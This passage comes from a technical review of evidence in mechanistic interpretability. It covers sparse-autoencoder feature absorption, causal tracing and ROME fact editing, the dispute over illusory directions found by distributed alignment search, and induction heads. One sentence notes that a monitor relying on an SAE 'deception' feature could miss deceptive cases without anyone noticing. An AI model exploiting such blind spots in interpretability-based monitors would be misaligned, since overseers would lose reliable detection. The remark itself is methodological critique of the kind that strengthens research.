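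Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered them all perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only in the presence of another. They also found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested on a real language model. It was more common in SAEs with more features or fewer active at a time, and the researchers think their measure underestimates it.

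Absorption is nearly invisible in a list of top examples, because the list includes only cases where the feature was active. Description scores are not much better, because a random sample of other texts will seldom contain the particular words the feature misses. Chanin and colleagues could find the gaps because anyone can list words that begin with S. No such list exists for a concept like deception, so a monitoring system that relied on a "deception" feature could miss cases without anyone noticing.

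### Whether a particular feature is real

Defenders of SAEs can reply that most of these results are averages. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. A label for one word is at least as easy to verify as a label for an abstract idea. So if 40 of 100 features sampled from a trained network stood for abstract ideas, and all 100 from a random network stood for single words, both sets could still earn the same average score.

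Good evidence supports this reply. The stable features in GPT-2 matter to its predictions, and token entropy rises through the layers only in trained networks. Paulo and colleagues also developed an intervention score, which measures how well a description of a feature's effect fits the text the network generates when that feature is altered. A trained SAE scored clearly better than one with random weights.

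The scores may also be too coarse. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Two of its measures could get worse as an SAE trained for longer. The description score gave nearly the same result each time Chanin ran it on the same SAE, but it couldn't reliably distinguish between SAEs of similar design. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

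The reply is right that an average score can't show that a feature is an artefact, but it follows that the score can't show that the feature is real either. Every named feature therefore needs its own evidence.

A suitable test starts with a written prediction of which texts should activate the feature and how strengthening or removing it should change the network's output. Researchers would check the predicted activations on several collections of text, across the whole range of activations, and on new texts written to fit the label or narrowly miss it. They would also look for texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature. To check the predicted effect on output, they would alter the feature and compare the result with that of equally large changes to well-labelled features from a frozen SAE on the same network. A network with random weights can't provide this comparison because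 its output is already meaningless. If the named feature changes the output as predicted and the frozen SAE's features do not, poor average scores are no longer a reason to doubt the named feature.

Ablating features that a study has singled out as important can show that they affect the model's output, but it doesn't test their labels. How researchers choose the features also matters. If they pick features at random and report how many pass, readers learn something about the SAE as a whole, but if they report five successes without saying how many features they tried, readers learn only about those five.

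Most labelling still falls well short of this. Some laboratories have reduced their work on SAEs, but naming features from their top examples remains common. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, labels features this way and cautions that the labels are "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names. This is reasonable as long as later readers keep the caution with the labels.

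Even the strongest example in a large collection may activate a feature far less than the strongest possible text would. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (November 2026) uses a model that writes texts to try to activate a given direction. The researchers tested it on 512 SAE features and kept the best of eight texts for each. For 31% of the features, that text produced a higher activation than anything in a collection of 10 million tokens, while for 11% it did not activate the feature at all. Generated texts could help researchers check labels against more than one source of examples. However, the study evaluates the descriptions based on these texts using detection and fuzzing, and SAEs for random networks can also do well on those tests.

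## Stored facts located by causal tracing

Researchers usually support claims about where a network stores knowledge by intervening on the network. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known example in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They argued that when a model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", it retrieves the fact from the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in its middle layers. An MLP is the feed-forward part of a layer and contains the layer's neurons.

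"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" gave two kinds of evidence that GPT models store facts in mid-layer MLPs. A method called causal tracing pointed to these MLPs, and an editing method called ROME could then change the facts a model stated by rewriting weights there.

### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that takes three runs of the model:

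1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal sentence and the researchers store every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses most of the information about what the sentence concerns, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

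The effect of that activation is the probability it recovers:

effect = P("Seattle" in the restored run) − P("Seattle" in the corrupted run)

Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where clean activations help most.

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, in layer 15, brought back 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. This early site was the new finding, because a strong effect in late layers at the end of the sentence, which they also found, is expected where the model is about to produce the answer.

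The researchers then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They restored ten neighbouring layers at once because restoring a single MLP's output had almost no effect, so even the original evidence pointed to a stretch of layers. For some facts, an earlier token was decisive, such as "Windows" in "Windows Media Player".

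From these maps, they proposed that each middle-layer MLP receives a representation of the subject and adds some of the properties it has memorized about that subject to the residual stream. Attention heads in higher layers would then copy the result to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

### How ROME edits a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value Wk is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes a key k\* for the subject by averaging over short texts that end in its name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it, with a penalty for changing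 what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key produces that value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a matrix computed from the keys that occur in ordinary text, and it keeps the disturbance to other memories small. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and k\* has length 1, the new output for any key k is

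Ŵk = Wk + (k\* · k)(v\* − Wk\*)

After the edit, the subject's own key produces v\*, a perpendicular key produces the same output as before, and the output for a key with a similarity of 0.6 changes by 60% as much as the subject's. The edit adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output, so it closely resembles patching a single direction in the activations.

ROME worked well in a test of 7,500 false facts on GPT-2 XL. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also inserted the facts but reduced that figure to 40.4%.

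Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at other layers and tokens. Edits carried over best to reworded prompts when made at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to where the MLP effects had peaked. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

This comparison was between two averages over many facts, which can match even when the results for individual facts don't. Suppose layer 6 is the best place to edit every fact, while tracing peaks at layer 3 for half the facts and layer 9 for the other half. Both averages are layer 6, but tracing gives the wrong layer for every fact.

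### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison for individual facts. They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact they edited nine different layers, one at a time, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at that layer. They measured success by how far the edit raised the probability p of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

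rewrite score = (p after − p before) ÷ (1 − p before)

An edit that raises "Paris" from 2% to 99% scores 0.97 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.99.

If ROME works by replacing a stored fact, edits should be more successful where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit.

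The researchers also fitted regressions to see how much of the variation in ROME's results they could predict from the choice of layer alone, and how much more they could predict by adding the tracing effect.

| Measure of success | Explained by layer alone | Explained by layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| New answer on the edited prompt | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| New answer on reworded prompts | 27.9% | 30.3% |
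| Unchanged answers for similar subjects | 1.1% | 1.5% |

The first row is the famous result, but it's weaker than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict, and the 94.7% probably reflects mostly the failure at the last layer. The second row is a better test because the choice of layer leaves most of the variation in scores on reworded prompts unexplained, yet tracing still adds only 2.4 percentage points.

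When Hase and colleagues kept only the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing raised the explained share of variance in edit success only from 92.7% to 92.9%. This is evidence against the idea that tracing predicts edit success poorly because the model spreads each fact over so many layers that any edit hits part of it.

Inserting a false fact might also be the wrong task, since tracing is meant to locate the true one. The researchers therefore tried other edits, including erasing the true fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the correct answer even when noise was added to the subject. This last task closely resembles causal tracing, and here tracing added 3.2 points, the largest gain for any task and editing method. For erasing facts with ROME, where knowing the location ought to matter most, tracing added essentially nothing. GPT-2 XL,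 a second dataset and another localization method gave similar results. All the tests used short English prompts about simple relations, and neither model is large by current standards.

### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of location

The mistake was to infer that the model normally stores or reads a fact at a layer because an edit there changes the answer. Later layers read the residual stream, which sums the contributions of earlier layers, so one large contribution can outweigh the rest. Suppose five layers each add 1 to the score for "Seattle" over "Paris" and a sixth adds nothing. If an edit makes the sixth layer contribute −8, the total falls from 5 to −3 and the model answers "Paris", even though the sixth layer never held the fact.

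ROME searches for a vector that produces the new answer, so an edit is likely to succeed whether or not the layer stored the old fact. Success is therefore very weak evidence that the layer stored it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so.

The original conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact already implied that edits might work away from a fact's normal location. Researchers could therefore have considered the rival explanation in 2022, and to test it they only needed to compare the two methods one fact at a time. This looks like premature closure, but a mild case, because Meng and colleagues did try other layers and tokens.

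Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a different behaviour, truthfulness. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B. A standard edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same edit to random sets of 16 heads often had no noticeable effect. A researcher could easily have stopped there, but when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit to each set, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the entire model. Five of 24 single heads chosen at random also matched fine-tuning. The selected heads had stood out because the standard edit suited them.

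### What tracing still shows

None of this refutes the tracing measurements. Restoring a clean activation at the subject's last token does bring back the answer, so later layers can use what it contains. Hase and colleagues accept this as a finding about how information flows through the model. It has also held up in newer models. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the strongest effects still fall on that token in GPT-J, two Qwen models and LLaMA-3.

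Causal tracing identifies the layer less consistently than the token. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in GPT-2 XL with three wordings of the prompt, and the peak moved between layers 12, 16 and 20. If the fact were stored at a fixed layer, rephrasing the prompt should not move the peak. However, the prompts were few and hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate a typical shift.

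### Locating and editing in recent work

Researchers still use tracing to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, uses it to choose a range of layers for each model. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) helps explain why this works tolerably well. In three models, it compares editing each fact at its own best layer with editing all facts at one fixed layer. On the false facts used to test ROME, edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded 98.7% of the time at the fixed layer and 100% of the time at each fact's best layer. The best layer depended much more on the model than on the fact, so an average over many traces can suggest a reasonable layer without locating any particular fact.

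The layer chosen by causal tracing is seldom the best one to edit. Edits at traced layers worked better than edits at random layers, but mostly worse than edits at layers that Datta and colleagues chose using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each weight. On WikiBio, a harder dataset, edits to GPT-2 XL scored 0.69 at the traced layer, 0.75 at the gradient-based layer and 0.83 at the best fixed layer.

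How closely tracing and editing agree also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at layers and word positions with stronger average effects. Both results are compatible with the earlier study, because tracing and editing can agree across layers on average without agreeing for individual facts.

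To examine what an edit does inside the model, Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL output Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace, and converted the residual stream into token scores after each layer. In the original model, "South" (for South Africa) first became the top token at layer 42. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. If ROME had simply replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

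Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, provide much broader evidence that edits override facts. They trained a single mask for thousands of different edits. The mask sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero, and they tested it on edits not used in training. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the layer's weights made the model prefer its original answer again in 82% of ROME edits. Across three models and two editing methods, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. When the mask was active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

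Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress the old fact by writing an exaggerated signal, to which attention heads in later layers respond too strongly. This fits the measured probabilities, since GPT-2 XL gave its original correct answers an average probability of 4.5% before editing but gave the false ones 87% after ROME. The recovered answers do not show where the model had stored the facts, though, because ROME adds its change to the old weights without erasing them. A fact could have survived in the edited layer, in other layers, or in both.

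## Patching a single direction and the dispute over illusions

ROME can make a model give a new answer by writing one well-chosen vector into a layer that may never have stored the old answer. Activation patching seems safer when researchers copy a component's whole activation, because the network itself produced those values on another input. If they copy only part of the activation, they can create a combination of values that the network never produces.

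### Subspace patching and distributed alignment search

If a feature is a direction in activation space, testing it means changing the activation along that direction and leaving the rest alone. Let a be the activation on the current input, a′ the activation on another input, and v a direction of length 1. Subspace patching replaces a with

a + (v·a′ − v·a)v

The number v·a measures how far the activation extends along v. The patch replaces this number with its value from the other input and leaves the activation unchanged in all directions perpendicular to v. Researchers can also patch several mutually perpendicular directions at once.

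Activation space contains infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to search it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about the steps the network takes, for example that it computes which of two names came first and uses this to choose a name. The hypothesis predicts what the output should be if only the name order came from another input. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the direction v so that patching along it produces the predicted outputs as reliably as possible. Researchers usually measure success by interchange accuracy, the share of patches that produce the predicted output.

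DAS selects a direction by how patching it affects the output. The network may normally use that direction, or the direction may affect the output only when patched.

### A toy network with a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the second possibility with a network of three hidden units. On input x the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2 times the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The third unit carries x to the output. The first unit also carries x but is disconnected from the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always zero.

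Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5. Patching the working unit turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Now patch along (1, 1, 0) instead, which has to be divided by √2 to have length 1:

v·a′ − v·a = 5/√2 − 1/√2 = 4/√2

patched units = (1, 0, 1) + (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (3, 2, 1)

output = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

For any two inputs x and x′, patching from x′ into x sets the units to ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. The patch gives exactly the output for x′, even though the third unit, which normally produces the output, still holds x.

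Patching the disconnected unit alone does nothing, because the output ignores it. Patching the dormant unit alone replaces 0 with 0. Together they succeed because the effect of a patch in this network is a product. If w = (0, 2, 1) is the list of weights that the output gives to the units, then

effect = (v·(a′ − a)) × (v·w)

For the direction (1, 1, 0), the first factor comes from the disconnected unit, whose activation differs between the inputs, and the second comes from the dormant unit, which can change the output.

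### Name order in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model completes with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. It had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads.

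The researchers used DAS to find a name-order direction among this MLP's 3,072 neurons, and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch should make the model predict "John". They mainly measured the percentage by which the patch reduced the logit difference between the two names. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average. The test sentences used names, objects, places and templates that were not in the DAS training data.

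An MLP turns its 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so the layer's output doesn't depend on at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space. The researchers could therefore split the DAS direction exactly into a disconnected part, which lies in those dimensions, and a connected part. In the residual stream, they approximated the connected part as the part that three of the later heads can read.

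| What the patch replaced | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

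The MLP direction behaves much like (1, 1, 0) in the toy network. Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the direction's effect, although that part has no effect of its own. Patching the whole MLP even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The disconnected part also differs far more between the two name orders than the connected part.

The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when reduced to its connected part. Makelov and colleagues separately calculated the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The researchers also found that the earlier heads write to the residual-stream direction. They conclude that DAS can find both faithful and illusory directions, and that the residual stream is a safer place to search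 because everything earlier layers contribute at that token passes through it.

As a control, they also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. DAS then found a direction with a stronger effect than the one in the trained MLP, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

### Factual recall and rank-one edits

The second experiment used GPT-2 XL and pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, DAS learned a direction to patch in an MLP so that the model would give one landmark's city for the other. These patches often worked, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP.

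This is closely related to how ROME edits facts. ROME changes an MLP's output matrix from W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. If h is the list of neuron activations, the edit and a patch from h′ add the following to the MLP's output:

edit: (b·h)a

patch: (v·h′ − v·h)Wv

Patching a single direction and making a rank-one edit to the weights both add a fixed vector to the MLP's output, scaled by a number that depends on the activation along one direction. Makelov and colleagues prove that every such patch has a matching rank-one edit that makes the same change to the output at the patched token. Using the edit instead of the patch made a negligible difference to the model's predictions.

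The reverse holds only approximately. To imitate ROME's edits, the researchers had to patch from an activation of all zeros and let v have any length. The imitation was close in layers 20 to 35, but it depended almost entirely on the disconnected part of v. Without that part, the patch achieved less than 0.1% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability.

This offers a mechanism for Hase and colleagues' earlier finding that ROME can succeed at layers where causal tracing has little effect. An edit can activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never held the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't object to editing a model this way, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

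They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. An MLP can write nearly any vector to the stream if its neurons take suitable values, and its neurons usually preserve enough of their input to distinguish the feature's values. However, they demonstrated the effect in only two tasks, using directions they had produced to expose the problem, and no published explanation failed as a result.

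### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had developed. They reject the word "illusion" and think the evidence from real language models is weak.

Wu and colleagues begin with the test that compares the effect of a direction with that of its connected part. If the connected part alone has a much smaller effect, the direction counts as illusory. They apply this test to the toy network's working unit, (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is a good explanation. Directions perpendicular to (0, 2, 1) do not affect the output, so the working unit splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). In their calculation, patching the connected part from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output only to 1.8, so the test would wrongly classify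 the working unit as illusory.

This result depends on a detail. The connected part has a length of about 0.45, and Wu and colleagues patch along it without rescaling it to length 1, although the test in the original paper does rescale it. They say in a footnote that rescaling would make the supposed illusion even larger. In this example it does the opposite:

effect = (4/√5) × √5 = 4

The output then rises from 1 to 5, and the working unit passes the test. But (1, 1, 0) passes too, because its connected part also points along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the working unit keeps 20% of its effect and (1, 1, 0) keeps 40%. Neither version of the test identifies the working unit, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable here, though not for the reason they give. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where the connected part can point anywhere in a space of 768 dimensions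 instead of along a single line.

Wu and colleagues also argue, more generally, that even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part, because activations vary with the inputs and nothing keeps this variation out of directions that later layers ignore. They agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, but consider this a simple fact about the geometry of representations.

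They also point out that the toy network has more than one correct description. Its output can be written as x − x + x, where the terms are the contributions of (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and the working unit. Patching the first term gives x′ − x + x and patching the last gives x − x + x′, both of which equal x′. On this reading, the network copies its input in two ways, and DAS has found one of them.

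They are also unconvinced by the experiments. They regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since their own work on another model reached about 85%. They add that the logit measure can mislead, because a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. But GPT-2 was far from that example, with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. A 46.7% reduction leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1, so the model still answers correctly but is much less sure. Makelov and colleagues argue that this matters because several components usually share such a task, and three effects of this size would change the answer.

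The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts, and the researchers tested it on the same pair. Their hypothesis was only that the patched model would return the other input's answer, which is true of any patch that works. Such a direction shows what optimization can do with one example, but it wouldn't persuade a careful user of DAS that the method had found where the model stores facts. Makelov, Lange and colleagues partly concede this in the conference version of the original paper (2024), where they say the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who led the development of DAS, co-wrote both that version and the reply.

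Wu and colleagues also repeated the name-order experiment. Interchange accuracy was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% among the MLP's neurons, close to the original figures. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order, so both teams agree that it is the wrong place to look for that information. A researcher might have accepted the MLP direction based on the logit measure but would have rejected it based on accuracy.

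### Why the original authors call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues admit that calling an explanation illusory requires some idea of the true explanation, which is hard to define. They also take seriously the possibility that the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the name order but whose contributions cancel. Patching one of them would then expose a real but hidden part of the computation. Researchers have seen partial cancellation of this kind between whole attention heads.

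They think this is less likely for three reasons. The direction exists even when the MLP's weights are random. Strong features that cancel almost exactly seem unlikely to be common. If their argument is right, nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a direction, but the circuits researchers have found usually involve few components, so it would be surprising if all of these MLPs took part in the task.

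The random-weights result is the most persuasive of these because it is a direct measurement. The claim about cancellation is a judgement about what is plausible, and nobody has measured how often features cancel.

The argument also depends on attention heads and MLPs being the right units of explanation. In the toy network, rotating the hidden units can make (1, 1, 0) the working unit and turn the other two into a new disconnected and dormant pair. Makelov and colleagues concede that their case would be much weaker if researchers could mix activations from different components in this way. They reply that heads and MLPs do different jobs in a transformer, so mixing them would give less principled explanations.

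### What would settle the dispute

Neither side names an experiment that would settle the dispute, but both describe evidence they would find convincing. Makelov and colleagues want a direction to keep its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and evidence that earlier components write to it and later ones read it. Wu and colleagues want high interchange accuracy on examples not used to train DAS, for a substantial hypothesis about the computation. They take 100% accuracy to show that the hypothesis is faithful for the interventions tested.

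Suppose DAS found an MLP direction with 95% accuracy on new sentences, while patching the whole MLP had no effect. Makelov and colleagues would suspect a dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues say they would see a well-supported case as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". The two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether an explanation should cover states the network never enters by itself. The stricter standard, which excludes those states, is right for claims about how a network normally does a task, but high accuracy is enough for claims about what patching can make the network do.

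Interchange accuracy also can't show that a location is unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logic problems and tested every candidate location. A single algorithm often matched several parts of the same network with perfect accuracy.

### Learned directions that outdo the whole activation

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, November 2026) replaces the question of whether a direction is illusory with one that is easier to measure. It compares patching each learned direction with patching the whole activation at the same place. Patching the whole activation involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on there.

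They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output the opposite way. In GPT-2's MLP, the direction scored 46.7% and the whole activation scored −8%, so if the approximation holds there, the rest of the activation contributes about −55%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz first trained DAS on the final activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. They used 14 models and up to 90 tasks, for 1,168 combinations. With its usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect, DAS found a direction with a larger effect than the whole activation in 1,103 combinations. The typical effect was 1.64 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective,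 to match the effect of changing the whole input, the typical result was within 3% of that target, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

They then tested 18,221 places inside six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. This pattern, which Makelov and colleagues described, seems to be common, but the effects were mostly small. Half were below 4% of the effect of changing the whole input, and nine in ten were below 43%.

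All these places were in the residual stream, so searching there offers less protection than the earlier advice suggests. The residual stream at one token is a bottleneck only for information that passes through that token, and later positions can also draw information from other tokens. Much of the excess came from directions that changed how strongly later positions attended to the patched token.

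Comparing effect sizes does not catch every dormant pathway. In the toy network, for example, patching along (1, 1, 0) has exactly the same effect as patching all three units. The comparison can also flag directions that other evidence supports. Patching the residual-stream direction for name order scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their check cannot distinguish an illusion from latent structure. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation beside the effect of every learned direction. If patching the whole activation at a location has no effect, they advise against treating a learned direction's effect there as evidence that the network uses that location.

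Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing directions differently. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible and patches them only afterwards, so the training never rewards a large patching effect. The new results support this approach, because the excess depends heavily on the training objective.

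### Activations outside the normal range

In the toy network, the normal hidden states all have the form (x, 0, x), but the patched state (3, 2, 1) does not. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) investigates how interventions create such states and when they matter.

Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce points outside the normal range for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also tested three methods used in practice: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and a version of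 DAS. All three moved activations away from their normal distribution, though this alone does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

The shift is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it. The researchers call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs. Their example is a small network that separates class A from class B using three hidden units. Normal A inputs activate the first or second unit, normal B inputs activate none, and no normal input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input makes the network answer A, as a researcher would hope. But for one of the two B inputs, the answer changes entirely because of the third unit.

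Grant and colleagues report that the effect disappears when they move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of normal A activations, and say this confirms their diagnosis. This is weak confirmation because the nearest mixture is the average of the two A activations, which the network doesn't classify as A either. The effect also disappears for the other B input, where the patch had worked through an ordinary unit.

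A hidden pathway may also show up only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the patched network answers A as intended, but a mild signal from elsewhere in the network can switch the answer to a third class. The same signal would not switch the answer in an unpatched run.

To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues add a term to DAS training that pulls patched activations towards normal ones with the same values for the hypothesis's variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the shift without lowering accuracy, as long as the term had a small weight. On artificial data, training with a version of this term alone reduced a measure of the shift from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of training. The researchers caution that a smaller shift does not rule out a hidden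 pathway, and they have no general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, tries to automate that distinction. It measures how far each patched activation lies from the average normal one, allowing for how much normal activations vary. It flags distances above 2, then labels a flagged activation pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect, and harmless otherwise. But the size of a patch's effect is weak evidence of which pathway it uses. The distance threshold is also doubtful for long vectors. If activations of 768 numbers follow a normal distribution, their typical distance is about 28, so almost every unpatched activation would be flagged too unless the software rescales the distance.

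The *reward-lens* documentation also cites Grant and colleagues for the claim that a non-trivial fraction of large patching effects are spurious. Their experiments showed that shifts are common in real models but demonstrated hidden pathways only in small artificial networks. The 4,300 places that Tanyel and Ayvaz found are closer to an estimate for language models, although they concern only directions trained to have an effect.

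## Induction heads as the cause of in-context learning

Distributed alignment search can mislead because it selects a direction based on its effect. Ablating whole attention heads involves no such search, but a head can have two functions, and ablation removes both. This problem affected one of the best-known claims in the field, that induction heads cause in-context learning.

In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve at a task by using information in its prompt, without changing its weights. For example, given "hot: cold, big: small, wet:", a model may answer "dry" even though the prompt never mentions opposites.

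An induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again. The head attends to "Dursley" and raises its score as the next token. A head in an earlier layer makes this possible by copying information about each token to the next position. The position of "Dursley" therefore records that "Mrs" came before it, and the induction head can match this with the new "Mrs". The rule works for any pair of tokens, so the head can continue a repeated random sequence that was not in the training data. It can also make predictions worse, for instance when the story first mentions "Mrs Potter".

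### The evidence from 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 attention-head ablations. They counted a head as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token and raised that token's score.

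They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts text when it has read more of it. Later researchers call this measure the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the difference between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never showed the jump.

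To go beyond this correlation, the researchers changed the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it sooner. Their strongest evidence was that removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference. They did not run this ablation on their large models.

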